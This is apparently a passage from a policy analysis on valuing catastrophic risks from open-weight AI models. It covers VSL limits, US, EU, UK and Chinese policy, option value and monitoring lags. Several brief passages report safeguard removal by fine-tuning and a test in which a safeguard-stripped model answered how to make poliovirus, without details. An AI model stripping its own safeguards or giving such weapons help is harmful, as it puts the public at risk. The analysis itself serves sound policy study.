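Ana and Ben disagree about how many attackers would find another model. They could learn more by testing which alternatives are as capable as the restricted models and tracking how soon rivals catch up. Ana and Carla disagree about whether an attack could kill a million people, and about how much weight to give an event that has never happened. More data on how many attackers would switch models would not settle that disagreement, because Carla would still approve the restriction even if it were only 7 percent effective.

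## How should a small chance of a catastrophe be counted?

When an analyst multiplies probability by loss, one very unlikely event can outweigh every other harm. Suppose a new open-weight model would add $1 billion a year in fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, plus a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an engineered disease that kills 100 million people. The disease adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, worth $14.2 billion at the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per death. That is 93 percent of the total expected harm. If the chance is 1 in 10 million instead, the disease adds only $142 million, or 12 percent.

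A restriction that prevented all this harm for $5 billion a year would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. No available data can show which probability is right.

### Where the value of a statistical life stops working

At $14.2 million each, 100 million deaths come to $1,420 trillion, which is more than ten times what the world economy produces in a year and more than anyone could pay. The value of a statistical life (VSL) applies only to small changes in each person's risk. Scaled up to a 50 percent chance of death, it would imply that a person would pay $7.1 million to avoid that risk, and hardly anyone has that much money.

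The amount people would pay to avoid a risk rises more slowly than the risk well before that point. In a 2020 paper on Covid-19, the economists Robert Hall, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow estimated that society would give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the disease if its death rate was 0.44 percent, and 41 percent if the rate was 0.81 percent. The second death rate is 84 percent higher than the first, but the payment is only 46 percent higher.

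US guidance already warns against this kind of scaling. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is in force, analysts should not take a value from a study of small changes and apply it to large ones. OMB (2023) kept a softer form of the rule in its draft revision.

The VSL can still be used for a huge catastrophe if the policy changes each person's risk only slightly. In the opening example, the restriction cuts the yearly chance of the disease by 1 in 100,000. If the victims were spread evenly over the world's 8.2 billion people, each person's risk of dying would fall by about 1 in 8 million, which is worth $1.73 at the US value. People in rich countries can afford that. Added up over 8.2 billion people, these payments come to the same $14.2 billion, and the $1,420 trillion is only a step in calculating that total.

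The VSL also excludes the harm a catastrophe would do to survivors, because wage studies measure the risk of dying while the rest of society carries on. If a disease killed a third of a country, the survivors would lose hospitals, food supplies and much of their income, and an analyst would have to estimate those losses separately.

### What official guidance says

Neither version of Circular A-4 has a separate rule for catastrophes. Both call for a formal analysis of probabilities when a rule's yearly effects reach $1 billion, and both let agencies present scenarios without probabilities when the science is too uncertain. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls the 2003 guidance vague on this point and describes catastrophes whose probability nobody can quantify as a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis.

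The 2003 and 2023 versions of Circular A-4 differ on risk aversion, the preference for a certain outcome over a gamble with the same average. The 2003 version tells agencies to assume risk neutrality unless they explain why not, so a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. OMB dropped that assumption in 2023 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2023, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Mondaq's *Why Is Risk Aversion Unaccounted for in Environmental Policy Evaluations* argues that risk neutrality makes sense when only a regulation's own effects are uncertain, because a large population shares those risks. It makes less sense when the regulation reduces a danger that already exists, such as catastrophic climate change, because the regulation then works partly as insurance, and people routinely pay more for insurance than their average loss.

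OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) included a formula for this extra value. If *p* is the probability of a loss and *a* is the share of income a person would have left, the certain payment that is as bad as the gamble is:

**income × (1 − [p × a^(−0.4) + (1 − p)]^(−2.5))**

The exponents come from OMB's default estimate of how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The table applies the formula to someone with an income of $50,000 and a 1 percent chance of a loss.

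| Share of income lost | Average loss | Equivalent certain payment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 | $5.03 | 1.01 |
| 50% | $250 | $397 | 1.6 |
| 90% | $450 | $1,841 | 4.1 |
| 99% | $495 | $6,066 | 12.3 |

Risk aversion therefore hardly matters for fraud spread over many victims, but it could multiply the value of preventing an economic collapse. It can also favor openness over restriction. OMB noted that a rule is worth more if it helps most when things are already going badly. Defenders might need open-weight models most during a major cyberattack, and risk aversion would then increase the value of keeping those models available.

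OMB also wrote that agencies should not omit an effect just because it is highly uncertain, and that worst-case figures alone are of limited use because they do not show the other possible outcomes. It conceded that analysts struggle to estimate what people would pay to avoid unprecedented risks. Since OMB rescinded this version in 2025, an agency that wants to count risk aversion must justify doing so.

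European guidance relies more on precaution. In a 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, the European Commission said officials may act before scientists can determine a risk with enough certainty. Officials should still examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, keep the measure proportionate, and review it as evidence arrives. The Commission gave no method for weighing a very small probability against a very large loss. Under this guidance, officials could justify a temporary limit on a release more easily than a permanent one.

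The UK Treasury's 2022 *Green Book*, its manual for appraising policies, uses a standard discount rate of 3.5 percent. Of that, 1 percentage point allows for the chance that some disaster will wipe out or radically change a policy's returns. This allowance reduces the present value of future benefits, including the benefit of preventing a catastrophe.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The agency had industrial sites in mind. The hypothetical model in an earlier example, which added one attack with 5,000 deaths every 50 years, would cause such an event 100 times as often as the limit allows. Officials can apply such a limit without putting a price on a death, but they still have to estimate the frequency.

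### Losses without an upper limit

In the formula above, the payment approaches a person's whole income as the possible loss approaches 100 percent, however small its probability. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, showed in a 2009 paper on climate change that this effect can determine the result of an entire analysis. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, they fall so fast that the worst outcomes add little to the average. When evidence is scarce, the curve may have a "fat tail", in which the probability of ever-larger disasters shrinks slowly. If total ruin is also infinitely bad, the expected loss has no upper limit, and society should give up almost everything to reduce the risk slightly. William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under special assumptions, and that people do not treat small chances of disaster as infinitely bad. Robert Pindyck showed that once an analyst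 limits how bad ruin can be, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. Weitzman agreed that some limit was necessary but stressed that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets it. Taken literally, Weitzman's original argument would rule out any open release with a fat-tailed risk, as well as any restriction with such a risk, for example one that might leave researchers without the tools to stop a pandemic.

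### Posner on pricing extinction

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that governments should apply cost-benefit analysis even to human extinction. One of his examples was a particle accelerator on Long Island that some people feared might create matter capable of destroying the Earth. Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered very conservative, and supposed that the accelerator had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing it each year. The expected loss was then $60 million a year, which an analyst could compare with the value of the research.

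The $600 trillion comes to less than $100,000 for each person alive at the time. At today's value of $14.2 million per person and a population of 8.2 billion, the same 1-in-10-million chance would cost $11.6 billion a year, almost 200 times as much. The choice of value could therefore decide whether a project passes a cost-benefit test.

Posner suggested two methods for cases in which nobody knows the probability. Under the first, break-even analysis, a government that refuses to spend $5 billion a year on a restriction is acting as if the restriction would cut the yearly chance of extinction by less than 1 in 120,000. The second is to look for a range of precautions whose benefits clearly exceed their costs, without trying to find the ideal amount.

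For an open-weight model, that range might include spending a few million dollars on testing before release, but not banning all open models. Posner's approach is less helpful for choices in between, such as whether to withhold one very capable model.

### Sunstein on the worst case

Under the maximin rule, officials choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Cass Sunstein is a Harvard law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it can sacrifice large and likely gains to avoid remote dangers. He finds it more attractive when officials cannot assign probabilities at all, or when the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail, provided that removing the worst case does not cost too much or eliminate very large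 gains.

Suppose officials cannot say how likely a model's release is to cause a pandemic. If a $5 billion restriction would rule out that pandemic, Sunstein's conditions arguably support it, since the cost is less than 0.02 percent of US output. If attackers could use an equally capable foreign model, the pandemic would remain possible, and the maximin rule would give no reason to pay for the restriction. The availability of substitutes therefore weakens this argument even more than it weakens an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a partial reduction in risk still counts as a benefit.

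Sunstein also points out that new technology may bring "miracles", or unlikely but enormous benefits. An open model might help an outside scientist discover a treatment that saves millions of lives, and restricting the model could prevent that discovery. Officials then have to decide which worst case is worse, and probably which is more likely. They may have some evidence about likelihood. Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute produced wide but usable ranges for biological attacks, and discarding them would waste information.

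### Shulman and Thornley on ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Some philosophers argue for preventing catastrophes because extinction would deprive a vast number of future people of their lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think a democracy could not accept this argument, because giving future generations overwhelming weight would require extreme sacrifices from present citizens for tiny reductions in the risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more prevention, even if it gives future generations no weight.

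They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of one at 17 percent or more over a century. That gives an average American about a 1 percent chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then consider a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, including vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, and research on AI safety. They assume the package would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

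| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death (5 billion of 9 billion people die) | 0.055 points |
| Expected American deaths prevented, in a population of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per death | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted for ten years at 7 percent | $646 billion |

These inputs are deliberately cautious. With a cut of 0.5 points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The method stays within the limits of the VSL because each American's risk changes by only about 1 in 1,800, which is worth $3,850 at the lower VSL.

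The weak point is the assumption that the package cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that all fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This claim is a judgment about unprecedented events. With their cautious inputs, the package is not worthwhile if the true cut is below 0.062 points.

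Their conclusion does not carry over directly to open weights, because the AI measures in their package fund research rather than restrict models. A restriction that cost $50 billion over the decade would need to cut the risk by 0.0125 points to match the package's assumed value for money. Spending the same amount on vaccines and disease monitoring might achieve more, and would also protect people from natural outbreaks and from attackers who use foreign models.

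### Jones's calculation for AI

The same Charles Jones later asked what share of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. In slides on the work, Jones includes misuse, such as a very lethal virus that takes three weeks to cause symptoms. In the main paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the central formula is:

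**s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life**

Here *s* is the share of GDP spent on prevention. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and Jones starts with a low figure of 0.01. The risk is 1 percent over two decades. The value of remaining life is 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP a year.

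The full model lets the effectiveness of spending vary with the amount spent. In the main case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk that materializes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, or about $4.7 trillion in a $30 trillion economy. The results depend strongly on the assumptions.

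| Change to the main case | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending on prevention averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs. This happens when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. In the main case, optimal spending falls to zero if either prevention is five times less effective or the risk is lowered to 0.1 percent.

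Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that even with a 1 percent chance of doom, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid it. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion but observes that Jones does not say who would pay. This is a practical problem for open-weight models because a country that restricts its own developers bears most of the cost, while people everywhere share the protection.

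The formula shows how much is worth spending on prevention, but not whether restricting a particular model would reduce the risk. Jones has no data on how much risk each dollar removes. If closing a model's weights also hampered the outside research that makes AI safer, as NTIA feared, the restriction could increase the risk.

Jones (2025) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone, and asks how large a chance people should accept. If each percentage increase in consumption is equally satisfying however rich people are, the answer is 33 percent. If each increase becomes less satisfying as people get richer, the answer falls to 2 percent or below. But if AI also halves death rates, even quite cautious people should accept about 25 percent, because they are exchanging one risk of death for another. By this reasoning, the possibility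 that an open model will speed up medical research is a much better argument for accepting a catastrophic risk than the prospect of cheaper chatbots.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

These writers disagree less about values than their methods suggest. The table shows how much a restriction costing $50 billion over ten years would have to reduce the chance of disaster in that decade to be worthwhile. The comparison is rough because the writers define disaster differently and use prices from different years.

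| Valuation | Whose deaths count | Required cut in the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Posner, $600 trillion for extinction | Everyone's | 1 in 12,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious inputs | Americans' | 1 in 13,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, $11.8 million per death and 3 percent discounting | Americans' | 1 in 32,000 |
| Jones, about $6.7 million per person after ten years | Americans' | 1 in 46,000 |

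The thresholds differ by a factor of less than four, but opinions about the probability vary more. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. Those figures cover all AI. The risk that one open-weight release would add is much harder to estimate, and reasonable people could differ about it by a factor of a thousand.

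As with Righetti's figures, experience will not settle the matter, because ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence against an estimate of 1 in 10,000 per decade. Public opinion is also an unreliable guide. According to *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks*, people tend to overestimate small risks that receive publicity and to focus on the bad outcome instead of its probability, which puts pressure on agencies to regulate.

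Analysts can rely less on such numbers by studying smaller disasters that have happened before. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and note that pandemics this bad have occurred about once a century. If another such pandemic would cost as much, a $5 billion restriction is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of one by 0.031 percentage points, or about 3 percent of the historical rate. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that open-weight models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would raise the chance by somewhat more than 0.1 points. If so, a restriction on such models would have to prevent a little under a third of that increase to be worthwhile. Researchers can investigate whether it would by testing what the remaining models can do, without estimating the chance of human extinction.

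## Why did most government analyses decline to recommend restrictions?

None of the main official documents on open-weight models recommends a general ban on publishing weights. Officials most often cited a lack of evidence that open models add much harm, or a wish to keep the benefits of openness for their own economies. The absence of monetary values for misuse harms probably mattered less. Waiting for evidence is sensible if a government can still act on it later, but governments often can't once the weights are public.

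### An export rule for closed weights only

The US government came closest to restricting open weights in January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required companies for the first time to get a license before exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. The department planned to refuse most applications, though companies could send weights to most recipients in 18 friendly countries without a license.

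The rule exempted published weights. An American company would have needed a license to send a closed model's weights to a Brazilian firm, and it probably would not have received one. It could have published the same weights worldwide without a license.

According to the law firm Milbank's summary, *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls On Export, Reexport And Transfer* (2025), the exemption for open-weight models reflected the government's "present assessment of the balance of risks and benefits". Officials noted in the rule's preamble that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones. They described the general risks and benefits of advanced AI qualitatively, listing weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance as risks and healthcare, education and food as areas of benefit.

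The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one (Gibson Dunn, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI*, 2025). This exemption follows the same logic as NTIA's third condition for marginal risk. It would also have loosened the controls on closed models with each powerful open release.

Nobody found out how the exemption would work in practice, because on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then listed the rescission among its planned rules.

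### From tolerating open models to promoting them

President Trump's administration went beyond exempting open models and encouraged them. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House left the choice between open and closed release to developers and told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. It argued that startups can adapt these models freely, organizations with sensitive data can run them privately, and academic research depends on them. It also saw "geostrategic value" in American models becoming global standards. For biological misuse, the plan relied on other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing leading models for national security risks.

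In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary program for the government to test advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Citing three people familiar with the policy, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that the program would not cover open-weight models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped.

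The White House has not publicly explained this exemption. It finalized the program's rules in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the White House also did not comment on excluding open weights.

The same administration has restricted closed models. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its Claude models (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it turned the models off for all customers.

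### Europe, Britain and China

EU legislators gave most open-source models lighter duties and wrote in the AI Act's preamble that openly released software and models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. The UK government judged in its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation that open release had been beneficial overall, but it saw a case for exploring tests of the most powerful systems, including open ones, before release.

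China's government promotes open models. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published in July 2025, called for international open-source communities and easier access to AI. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't directly stop a laboratory from publishing weights. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee warned in a safety framework that flaws in open models spread to the products built on them and that criminals can adapt the models, but it did not propose a ban.

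Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel conclude in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" promote open AI while leaving its risks largely unaddressed. This describes American policy fairly but EU policy less accurately, because the EU requires developers of open models with systemic risk to test them and reduce the risk.

### Exceptions and pending bills

Legislatures have generally been more willing than executive agencies to impose legal duties on open models. The EU has done so, and the UK Parliament has made it a crime to possess or supply an image generator adapted to create child sexual abuse images.

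In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered open and closed models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Governor Newsom vetoed it the next month, objecting that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. The bill shows that legislators can set a dollar threshold for the harm they want to prevent without estimating how likely that harm is.

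The US Congress is considering similar powers. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. In November, three House members announced the outline of another bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline became a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act.

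*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that draft with two other proposals, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. None of the three is law, but all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If that requirement applied to every form of release, developers would need permission to publish weights.

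A power to block matters most for open-weight models, because a regulator that approves one by mistake has no second chance.

Some officials have also wanted to restrict Chinese open models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes the proposed measures as retaliation for alleged copying of American models, which would mean they had little to do with misuse.

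### Stated reasons and suspected motives

The table separates the reasons governments gave from those that others have suggested.

| Explanation | Governments that stated it | Others who suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| There is too little evidence to justify restrictions | US (NTIA) | – |
| Open models add little to existing risks | US (NTIA, for some risks; Commerce, in its export rule) | – |
| Harms without a price got little weight | None | An inference from the missing figures |
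| Attackers and users would switch to foreign models | US (NTIA) | Critics of export controls |
| Free-speech law may forbid restrictions | US (NTIA) | – |
| Open models help national industry | US (Action Plan), EU, China | Tech Brew and MacCarthy, for the 2026 testing program |
| Tests are pointless because users can remove safeguards | None | Tech Brew, for the 2026 testing program |

### Who had to prove what

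NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before the government restricted open weights. The Commerce Department, of which NTIA is part, accepted weaker evidence when it restricted closed ones. In its export rule, it argued that more capable AI models would help malicious people do serious damage, for example by helping non-experts make weapons. It therefore controlled closed weights because of what future models might do, but exempted open weights because of how their benefits and risks compared at the time.

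This difference is partly defensible, because the export rule was meant mainly to keep the best American models away from rival states, and in January 2025 the best models were closed. But the department's concern about non-experts making weapons applies at least as strongly to a model that anyone can download.

Whether a burden of proof makes sense depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would cause a net loss of $10 billion, and holding back a safe one would cost $1 billion. The expected losses are equal when:

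**chance the model is dangerous × $10 billion = chance it is safe × $1 billion**

If releasing a dangerous model would cause ten times the loss of withholding a safe one, the expected losses are equal when the chance of danger is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Above that, withholding the model is the better choice, even if the model is probably safe. A government that acts only when danger is more likely than not treats the two mistakes as equally bad. NTIA did not estimate the loss from either mistake, so readers can't tell whether its standard was too strict.

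### Did the marginal test decide the outcome?

The marginal test explains much of the 2024 conclusion, because NTIA found no clear extra risk from open models for most of the harms its size limit covered. The test may also explain the 2026 exemption, since Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the top American ones.

Unlike the marginal test, the reported exemption depends on how a developer releases a model, not on what the model can do. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a vendor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, so the exemption would let that version skip the government's tests even though it might be more capable.

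Tech Brew suggests that officials may have considered such tests pointless because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy mentions an experiment in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out.

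A better reply is that testers can first remove the safeguards and then measure what the model can do. The result would be more informative for an open model than for a closed one, because an attacker could use the open model in that state. Yoon's experiment did not measure uplift, since it did not compare the answer with what a search engine would provide.

### Did missing prices tilt the result?

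NTIA's rule about who had to provide evidence mattered more than the lack of a monetary estimate for misuse harms. If that lack had been decisive, benefits with an estimate should have outweighed harms without one, but NTIA valued neither the benefits nor the harms of open-weight models in monetary terms. No government said that it ignored misuse for lack of a monetary estimate.

The British law on image generators also counts against this explanation. Officials recommended it without putting a money value on its benefits, because it would cost the government very little and did not affect ordinary users. Governments will apparently act without such a figure when the remedy is cheap and narrow, but they have been less willing to when it would affect millions of legitimate users. An estimate of the harm would be most useful in those cases.

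### Would a ban only move people to other models?

NTIA warned that American restrictions would fail if other countries published similar models. An article in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development would not slow China and would shift the world's users toward Chinese models. A second article there argues that export controls on open models would stifle innovation at home and do little about domestic misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also opposes such controls and favors a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

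MacCarthy disputes the claim that a ban can't be enforced. Most people get weights from Hugging Face or run models on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. He compares a ban to gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals still get guns.

The comparison works only if a ban stops the people who would do the damage. Suppose a ban stops 70 percent of casual offenders but only 10 percent of determined ones, because the rest find a copy elsewhere. If casual offenders cause 10 percent of the harm and determined ones 90 percent, the ban prevents 16 percent of it (0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 90). If the shares are reversed, it prevents 64 percent. MacCarthy's argument is therefore stronger for harms that many unskilled people can cause, such as fraud and abuse images, than for attacks by well-organized groups. But the argument is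 weak for image generators that run on a laptop, because their users don't need a cloud company.

Substitution can also stop every government from acting, even if all would gain from acting together. Suppose a restriction would cost each of two countries $5 billion. If only one restricts, attackers switch to the other's models and each country avoids $2 billion of harm. If both restrict, each avoids $6 billion.

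| | Other country restricts | Other country does not |
|---|---|---|
| Your country restricts | +$1 billion | −$3 billion |
| Your country does not | +$2 billion | 0 |

Your country is better off not restricting, whatever the other country does. But if both countries reason this way, neither restricts, and each gets nothing instead of $1 billion. A government doing its own analysis would correctly reject restricting alone, but it would miss the value of an agreement. MacCarthy proposes negotiating an agreement with China, and would strengthen the American position by requiring safety tests for any model sold in the United States.

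### Free-speech law

NTIA mentioned that restrictions on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American appeals courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, for example in a 2000 case about encryption software. But in 2001, another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Model weights are harder to classify because they are long lists of numbers that no one can read as an argument or an explanation.

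Courts reviewing this kind of restriction often ask for evidence much like that in a cost-benefit analysis. In the lead opinion of a 1994 case about cable television, Supreme Court justices wrote that the government must show the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that the law would actually reduce them. A government with estimates of uplift and substitution could defend a restriction more easily than one that had only described the danger in words.

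The First Amendment may have made American officials more cautious about restricting open weights, but it can't explain why the UK and China also declined to ban them.

### Industrial advantage

The White House stated its industrial aims in the Action Plan. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross later said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source", according to Tech Brew. Tech Brew's reporter infers that officials left open weights out of the testing program to help American companies compete with cheap Chinese models.

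MacCarthy suspects the exclusion stemmed partly from a lobbying campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. The timing fits, but the campaign targeted possible restrictions on Chinese models, not safety tests. It may have influenced officials, or they may have wanted to promote open models anyway, as they had a year earlier.

Industrial advantage is a legitimate benefit in a cost-benefit analysis, but its size depends on whose gains count. If a restriction moves $1 billion of profit from American to Chinese developers, an agency that counts only effects on Americans records a $1 billion loss, while an analyst who counts everyone records no net loss. The advantage comes mainly from being able to sell and spread models, so it is a much stronger reason to avoid bans and long delays than to exempt open models from a test that takes a few weeks.

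### When waiting has value

Several governments chose not to restrict open weights "for now", which suggests that they could restrict them later. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation that it can be worth delaying a project that can't be undone, even if its expected benefits exceed its costs. Their reasoning applies to publishing weights, which can't be undone, whereas a government can lift a ban at any time.

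Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a year of testing would show whether it is. Publishing the weights would bring $1 billion of benefits in the first year and $4 billion in later years. If the model is dangerous, publishing them would also cause $5 billion of harm in the first year and $35 billion in later years.

| Policy | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Expected result |
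|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now | +$5 billion | −$35 billion | +$1 billion |
| Test for a year, then publish only if safe | +$4 billion | 0 | +$3.6 billion |
| Publish now and recall if dangerous | +$5 billion | −$4 billion | +$4.1 billion |

An analyst who compared only a permanent ban with immediate publication would choose publication, which is better by $1 billion. Waiting a year to publish is better by another $2.6 billion, because it avoids the worst outcome and gives up only one year of benefits.

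The last row shows when monitoring after release is the right policy. If a recall worked perfectly, the government should let the developer publish at once and monitor the results. If a later ban removed all of a dangerous model's remaining benefits but only part of its remaining harm, it would have to prevent at least 86 percent of that harm for immediate release with monitoring to do as well as waiting. That might be possible for a model that runs only in large data centers, but it is very unlikely for one that criminals have already saved on their own computers.

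### Would a ban cut off the evidence?

NTIA argued that a ban would prevent the research needed to decide whether a ban was justified. In the example, the year of testing might therefore reveal nothing. The government would then have to choose in the second year with no new information, and publishing would be worth only $0.5 billion because the first year's benefits would be lost. Even so, waiting is better than publishing immediately if testing has more than about a 16 percent chance of settling the question.

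Evidence gathered after a model's release also comes too late to inform the decision to release it. The best version of NTIA's argument is that this evidence can help officials decide about the next model and help companies improve their defenses. A government could get some of it without a public release by giving vetted researchers the weights, but NTIA rejected staged releases along with much broader bans.

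Waiting can also permanently reduce the benefits of publication. If users moved to a foreign model during the year and never came back, later publication might bring benefits of only $1 billion instead of $4 billion. Waiting would then be worth $0.9 billion, slightly less than publishing now. If a rival published an equally dangerous model during the year, most of the harm would happen anyway. A government therefore has the option to wait only if the developers it regulates are far enough ahead of those it doesn't.

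### Can monitoring work with a lag of months?

NTIA planned to watch closed models and act before open ones caught up. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models lag closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, which leaves little time. The Commerce Department issued its 2025 export rule without first publishing a proposal for comment, which saves many months, but it still gave companies 120 days to comply. A similar compliance period would take up all of a four-month lag, even without the time needed to test the models or write the rule.

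New legislation would be slower. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If a closed model showed a dangerous capability on the day the act became law, open models would be expected to have it 11 to 14 months before those measures took effect.

The government can act much faster with powers it already has, as its order to Anthropic showed. Khawam argues that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only if applied at the right points. An order to an American developer would have to arrive before the model is published, and officials would have to know by then that it was dangerous. Exempting open models from pre-release tests removes one of the main ways officials could learn that a model is dangerous.

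Monitoring could therefore support restrictions only if officials wrote the rules in advance and tied them to a test result. For example, a rule could require developers to delay publishing any model whose test results matched those of a closed model already judged dangerous. The rule would take effect as soon as a model met that condition, instead of a year later. NTIA's decision grid was a step toward such rules.

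### Would money values have changed the decisions?

Better monetary values for misuse harms probably would not have changed NTIA's 2024 decision not to recommend restrictions. The agency found that available models gave people no more help with weapons than the internet did, so the added harm from weapons would be zero whatever value was placed on each death. Fraud would have added some harm. The middle estimate in the earlier hypothetical calculation was £28 million a year for England and Wales, or roughly $200 million for a population the size of the United States. That is less than the $350 million to $1.23 billion a year that users worldwide were estimated to save with open models in 2025. The high estimate would be about $2.4 billion, but it assumes that criminals could not have committed 30 percent of the relevant frauds with any other tool, and better monetary values would not have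 shown whether that was true.

A price on sexual abuse images would not have changed the verdict either, because offenders used models below NTIA's size limit.

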